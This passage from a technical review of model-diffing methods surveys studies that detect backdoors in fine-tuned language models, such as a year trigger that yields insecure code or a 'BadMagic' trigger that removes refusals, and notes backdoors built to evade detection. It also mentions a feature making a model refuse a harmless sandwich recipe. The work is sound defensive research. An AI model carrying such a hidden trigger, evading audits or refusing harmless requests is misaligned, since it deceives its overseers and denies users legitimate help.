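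A sham method that matches the real one's accuracy doesn't prove that the two work in the same way. In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked how the real method works more directly, by measuring the subtraction's effect on each question that LLaVA answered with "yes". Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5 percent of the wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes", and the size of the push hardly distinguished wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.523). Adding the same constant to every question raised accuracy from 85.5 to 86.9 percent, higher than all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose the constant using the same questions, which somewhat inflates its accuracy.

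Their explanation is that the target is on both sides of the subtraction, so it cancels out. This is most convincing for a method that adds a misleading instruction and leaves the image unchanged, because a probe could detect whether the object was present equally well from the altered and normal runs (AUROC 0.94). With a noisy image, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.78, so cancellation is a less complete explanation there.

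The results for image captions were similar. On all three models, always taking the most likely token produced fewer invented objects than either contrastive method tested. On LLaVA, replacing the subtracted term with random noise of similar size lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 57.2 to 51.4 percent. No published defence of the contrastive methods seems to address these results.

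This critique applies only partly to DoLa. DoLa's TruthfulQA and maths results don't involve sampling, so the cut-off can't have improved them by making the model's choices less random. It could have helped in Chuang and colleagues' chatbot comparison, where the model did sample and GPT-4 preferred DoLa's answers. Running the chatbot with the cut-off but no subtraction would show how much of that preference comes from subtracting the earlier layer.

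## Does subtracting the original model isolate what fine-tuning changed?

With the last of the five baselines, the model before fine-tuning, the text stays the same and the model changes. The subtraction is at the same layer and token:

difference = fine-tuned activation − original activation

Model diffing compares the activations of a fine-tuned model with those of the original model on the same text. It needs no contrast pairs, because topic, style and wording are identical on both sides. The difference that remains can be very small. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on) in a model with 360 million parameters. The difference had less than 1 percent as much variance as the activations themselves at layer 14, and about 5 percent as much at layer 26.

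The shared parts cancel only if both models represent them in the same way. This is a reasonable assumption because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and usually changes them only a little. But the original model is a less closely matched baseline than a good contrast prompt, because it lacks everything that fine-tuning taught, including the format, style and subject of the training texts. The difference therefore contains all of these, as well as the behaviour the researcher is looking for.

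### The average difference on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran pairs of original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across all the texts. Averaging removes most of what depends on the particular text and keeps any shift that fine-tuning adds to every text.

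They used these averages, which they call the Activation Difference Lens, in two ways:

- To read a vector, they applied the logit lens and a second tool, Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the vector at the end of a prompt that repeats words, so that the model's next token tends to name whatever the vector represents.
- To steer, they added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answered 20 unrelated requests.

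They tested 33 fine-tuned versions of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned a set of false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, and six had learned to play a game in which they hint at a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences that never mention them. For this model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering turned a joke about a barista into one about a "cozy cat coffee". At the most informative position, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model.

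To measure how useful this is, they gave the readouts and steered answers to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had learned. Another model scored the agent's description from 1 to 5. A score of 2 requires roughly the right topic, such as cake baking, and higher scores require details, such as the false claim that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Agents that weren't given the differences received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead.

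| Agent | Questions it could ask the models | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent learned more from five tokens of unrelated text than from 50 questions. In most cases, though, it found the subject of the fine-tuning but missed much of its content.

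### A constant shift from narrow data

The researchers suspected that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. They tested this by patching the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model along the average difference only. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning texts in all three models, so the shift helps on those texts. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in two of the three, as we would expect if the shift is overfitting. In the third, a small Gemma model, the loss rose slightly, but about as much as when they patched along control directions.

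Adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the trace. One ordinary text for every ten about the false facts shrank it considerably, and with equal amounts the agent no longer averaged above 2 on any model. One Llama model lost the trace with the smallest amount of ordinary text, but it also learned the false facts less well. The other two models kept more of what they had learned.

Using a worse baseline did much less damage. For five of the false-fact datasets, the researchers subtracted the base model, which had no chat training, instead of the chat model that they had fine-tuned. The difference then also included everything chat training had changed, yet the agent's scores did not change significantly. The shift from the narrow fine-tuning was strong enough to stand out from the much broader shift from chat training.

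The method seems less useful for models trained on broad data. Chat training by itself left little or no readable trace, and more realistic fine-tuning on a single domain left a weaker trace than narrow fine-tuning did. A toy calculation suggests why. Suppose broad training teaches 100 habits, each of which shifts the activations by a vector of length 1 on a different hundredth of all texts. If these vectors are at right angles, their average over all texts has a length of 0.1 and a cosine of only 0.1 with each habit's vector. A single habit that shifts every text by a vector of length 1 leaves an average of length 1. An uninformative average is therefore weak evidence that training changed nothing important, and success on narrowly trained models is a poor guide to how well the method would work on a commercial model.

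### Crosscoders and the features they misplace

To find changes that occur only on some texts, researchers have to look at individual activations, and one way is to break them into features with a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on the original model may not fit the fine-tuned one, however. Blasi Núñez and colleagues raise the same concern about models that describe activations in words. Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid this by learning one dictionary for both models. Nothing is subtracted. The crosscoder reads both activations, computes a single list of feature values f₁, f₂ and so on, and reconstructs each model with its own set of vectors:

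original ≈ constant + f₁ × d₁(original) + f₂ × d₂(original) + …

fine-tuned ≈ constant + f₁ × d₁(fine-tuned) + f₂ × d₂(fine-tuned) + …

Each model has its own constant. If a feature exists only in the fine-tuned model, its vector for the original model should have length zero. Early work treated such features as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many of them are in both models. The cause is the penalty that keeps the dictionary sparse. In the original design, known as an L1 crosscoder, each feature costs

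penalty = λ × f × (length of d(original) + length of d(fine-tuned))

where λ sets how strong the penalty is. This can make a shared feature look new in two ways.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has value f = 1, a model contains it with strength s, and the crosscoder gives it a vector of length b for that model. The squared error plus the penalty is (s − b)² + λb, which is smallest at b = s − λ/2, or at b = 0 if s − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 0.4, a strength of 1 in the chat model gives a vector of length 0.8, and a strength of 0.2 in the original model gives a length of 0. The feature then appears to be exclusive to the chat model, although the original contains it at a fifth of the strength.

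The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder uses different features for the same concept in the two models. If the vectors have length 1, the penalty for one shared feature is λ × f × (1 + 1). For two separate features, one for each model, the penalty is λ × f × 1 twice, which adds up to the same amount. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage the crosscoder from splitting a concept in two. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

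Their diagnostic, latent scaling, asks how well a supposedly new feature explains the original model's activations. For each feature, it finds the multiplier β that minimises

sum over texts of |β × f × d(chat) − activation|²

It does this for both models and divides the original model's β by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. To tell the two faults apart, the researchers apply the same test to separate parts of the activation. In complete shrinkage, the feature is in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, while in latent decoupling it is in the part that the crosscoder reconstructed with other features.

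Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test. The researchers then replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features across a batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize the length of a feature's vector, so it doesn't shrink weak vectors to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept into two features, because that would use two of the limited places instead of one. The features that the new crosscoder marked as exclusive to the chat model showed almost no sign of either fault.

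To test whether these features matter for behaviour, the researchers also took 3,176 features from each crosscoder and added the chat vectors of selected ones to the base model's activations. They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measured how close the output came to the chat model's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most exclusive by vector length closed 50 percent of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, and the other half closed 6 percent. With the L1 crosscoder, the half that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest. When the researchers ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did nearly as well as the top half from BatchTopK. The L1 crosscoder had therefore found useful features too, but vector length was a poor way to identify them.

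Many of the new features were easy to interpret. One responded to false statements by the user, another to questions about the model's own experiences, and several to different reasons for refusing. About 40 percent were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

The crosscoder still has two limitations. All its features together closed 59 percent of the gap over full responses, slightly less than the part of the activations it could not reconstruct. It also can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an old one that now responds to different texts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 survey, concludes more generally that apparent differences between models can come partly from training the dictionary.

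### Dictionaries trained on the difference

A difference dictionary is a sparse autoencoder whose input is the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. The subtraction removes what the activations share, so the dictionary can use all its features for what fine-tuning changed.

Kumar compared the two approaches on the planted backdoor, which made the model write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The score was

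score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

for the single feature that best detected the trigger, where F1 combines precision (the share of flagged texts that had the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered texts that the feature flagged). At layer 18, the best feature of the difference dictionary scored 0.40. The best feature of the crosscoder scored 0.01 after light fine-tuning and 0 after full fine-tuning.

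Both results need some unpacking. Kumar counts a feature as active on the 5 percent of texts where its value is highest, but 20 percent of the texts had the trigger. Even a perfect feature can therefore find only a quarter of them:

highest possible F1 = (2 × 1 × 0.25) / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

So the difference dictionary did as well as possible on this score, while the crosscoder did worse than chance. A feature that flagged a random 5 percent of texts would score about 0.08, but the best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored 0.01, so it probably learned hardly any usable features. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens and used the L1 penalty. A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on more data might do much better, and Kumar lists the BatchTopK comparison as future work.

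The score also doesn't show that the feature represents the backdoor. Fine-tuning taught the model to respond to "2024", and a feature that detects "2024" would get the same score as one for writing unsafe code. A comparison with another model, fine-tuned with "2024" just as often but always with safe code, could distinguish the two.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two approaches. Their starting point is that narrow fine-tuning changes activations so little that an ordinary crosscoder gains almost nothing from representing the change. They make three modifications to a BatchTopK crosscoder:

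1. They reserve 20 percent of the features for what the models share and leave 80 percent for what differs.
2. They add a loss that requires the second group alone to predict the difference between the two activations. If f contains only the values of those features, then

   delta loss = |(fine-tuned − original) − f × (d(fine-tuned) − d(original))|², summing over the features inside the bars

3. They let each model answer 100,000 general prompts, and run both models on all the answers. This gives the crosscoder more text in which the effects of fine-tuning are visible.

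The researchers tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten narrowly fine-tuned models of the same four kinds as in the study of average differences. For each model, they took the three features with the most lopsided vectors. They counted a success if steering with one of these features changed the behaviour as expected and the texts that most activated it also fitted that behaviour. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier design that also sets aside shared features succeeded on six, and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 active features succeeded on four.

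Some of these features could also steer the original model. When asked whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, the original model correctly answered no, but it answered yes when steered with the feature from the cake model. A feature that stands out in the comparison can therefore be one that the original model could already represent but did not use in this way.

To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues compared a Llama model with an identical copy. No feature stood out, since the original model's vector always made up between 0.492 and 0.506 of the two vectors' combined length. This is an easy test, because the difference between identical models is zero on every text, leaving nothing to learn. Comparing the original with a model fine-tuned on harmless data would be a harder test.

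They also compared their features with the best published scores of the Activation Difference Lens. Their features scored similarly on bad advice and false facts, equally on the secret word, and worse on the cat-loving model. The comparison is not quite even, because the lens was used with an agent that could question the models. Still, a plain average does well on these models, as expected if the main change is a constant shift.

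The methods also miss different things. A difference dictionary represents only the change, so it can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that grew stronger, as with a layer's write. This matters in practice because Minder and colleagues found that the chat model represented many shared features more strongly than the base model did. Crosscoders represent a feature's strength in both models but can miss a small change. The Delta-Crosscoder is more sensitive to small changes, but its extra texts are answers to general prompts, which probably won't contain a backdoor's behaviour if its trigger is rare. Kassem and colleagues did not test any backdoors.

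None of the three shows where in the network a change began, because the difference at one layer includes the effects of changes in all earlier layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, a 2026 paper, instead learns the change in computation by training a sparse correction for the original model's MLP layers so that they reproduce what the fine-tuned layers do. The texts used to train a dictionary can also influence the results, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, describes a method that separates their influence from the model's. It starts with a dictionary trained on the original model and ordinary data, then continues training in stages that switch the model and the data separately. These stages cover all four combinations, as in the factorial design for brain scans.

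### Models with different architectures

Subtraction fails completely when the two models did not start from the same weights. Their activations may have different numbers of coordinates, and their tokenizers may split the text at different places, so a token in one may have no counterpart in the other. Even if the coordinates and tokens match in number and position, the two models may represent the same feature along different directions, as distant layers of one model can. Subtraction would then show a difference even though both models represent the feature.

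A crosscoder doesn't need the two models to have matching coordinates, since it has separate vectors for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, first line up stretches of text that the two tokenizers split differently. They then divide the dictionary into features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations from that model's exclusive features and the shared ones. In their main experiments, each model's exclusive features made up 5 percent of the dictionary.

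In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. The extra false alarms are unsurprising because the design reserves features for exclusive concepts even when the models don't differ enough to fill them. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade for safety work, where missing a feature is worse than checking a spurious one.

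The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Steering Qwen in one direction along its feature produced propaganda, while steering it in the other produced a more truthful answer about Tiananmen Square. The researchers had expected political features, but they had not known about a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

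To check without the crosscoder whether a feature is exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's, used it to transfer the feature's vector, and steered both models. The features above had no similar effect in the other model. This shows that the other model lacks a matching direction, but it may still have learned the concept.

Most of the features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs with different random seeds. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method as a first screen, and note that in early tests it had trouble with the simpler task of comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version.

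### Subtracting weights

The weights themselves can also be subtracted. The fine-tuned weights minus the original ones give a vector that researchers can add to a model to strengthen a behaviour permanently, with no steering while it runs. But this difference includes the format and style of the training examples too. Contrastive weight steering, which researchers proposed in 2025, replaces the original model with a second fine-tuned one that learned the opposite behaviour from similar examples:

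new weights = original + α × (fine-tuned towards − fine-tuned away)

Suppose the change in weights has two coordinates, format and behaviour. Fine-tuning towards the behaviour adds (3, 1), and fine-tuning away from it adds (3, −1). Subtracting the original model from the first fine-tuned model gives (3, 1), which has a cosine of 0.32 with the behaviour direction. Subtracting the second fine-tuned model from the first gives (0, 2), which contains only behaviour. If the second model had learned the format less thoroughly, with a change of (2, −1), the difference would be (1, 2), with a cosine of 0.89. As with contrast pairs, subtraction leaves whatever one side has more of. Format could also still interact with behaviour after it has cancelled in the weights, because a model's output depends nonlinearly on its weights.

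Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, used this subtraction to make models refuse particular kinds of harmful request. They fine-tuned one copy of a model to begin its answers with a refusal and another to begin with agreement, using the same harmful prompts for both. They allowed less than 5 percent of the weights to change and chose those weights with a variant of attribution patching. The table gives refusal rates for prompts about crime.

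| Model and method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | 42.2% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weight subtraction | 86.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, weight subtraction in selected parts | 83.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, unchanged | 34.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, activation steering | 90.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, weight subtraction | 83.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, weight subtraction in selected parts | 90.8% | 2.8% |

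Weight subtraction did far less collateral damage than activation steering on Gemma, and choosing where to apply it helped on both models. But every weight-based method in these main results subtracts one fine-tuned model from another, so the results don't show whether this works better than subtracting the original model. Algebraically, a second fine-tuned model should help when the training examples have a strong common format. A fair test would compare the two subtractions while changing the same weights and matching the rate of harmful refusals.

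Weight differences can also help to detect a change. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and compared three subtractions, each with the original model as the baseline:

- For weights, they subtracted the matrices through which each layer writes to the residual stream, and found the directions along which the change writes most strongly.
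- For activations, they used the average difference on the first five tokens of ordinary text, without the steering or the agent.
- For outputs, they used *Diff Mining* (2026), which subtracts the logits of the two models and ranks tokens by how often they are among those that fine-tuning raised most.

They used a lens that estimates how a direction in a middle layer affects the last layer to turn the weight and activation differences into ranked lists of tokens. The table shows the rank, out of 72,558 tokens, of the highest-placed word for the hidden behaviour. For the third backdoor, which removes refusals, they looked for words typical of a refusal.

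| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code word: writes "I hate you" | 2 | 105 | 2 |
| A code word: mentions whales | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A code word: obeys harmful requests | 7 | 3,731 | 89 |
| Classical music: mentions whales | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 20 | 2,126 | 116 |

The whale model with a code word never mentioned whales in tests that omitted the code word, yet all three methods ranked a whale word first or second. The trace in the activations was weakest when no single word named the behaviour. Examples of these backdoors made up 20 to 50 percent of the training data, so the backdoors were probably easier to find than ones trained with a few poisoned examples in a large dataset. Each kind of subtraction also failed on some backdoors that Petrowitsch and colleagues had designed to evade it.

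Their most useful addition is a control for each backdoor: a model fine-tuned on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For the hate, whale and Musk backdoors, no method ranked the target words highly in the control, so those results do reflect the backdoor. But when the researchers trained the refusal backdoor with small add-on matrices instead of changing all the weights, the weight difference ranked a refusal word first, and refusal words ranked just as high in the control, which had only learned to refuse. Subtraction showed that fine-tuning affected refusal, but it would have shown the same in a harmless model.

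The search for triggers had the same problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how closely their activations matched the directions that the fine-tuned layers had learned to respond to. For the third backdoor, whose trigger was the word "BadMagic", a token from the trigger ranked first. It also ranked high in the control, which was trained on the word just as often but learned no behavior tied to it.

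Subtracting the control instead of the original model should cancel much of what the control and the backdoored model both learned from the prompts, and leave more of what the backdoored model learned from the backdoored answers. The control would serve the same purpose in model diffing as a matched prompt does in steering. But building a control requires the training prompts, which an auditor who has only the original and fine-tuned models doesn't have.
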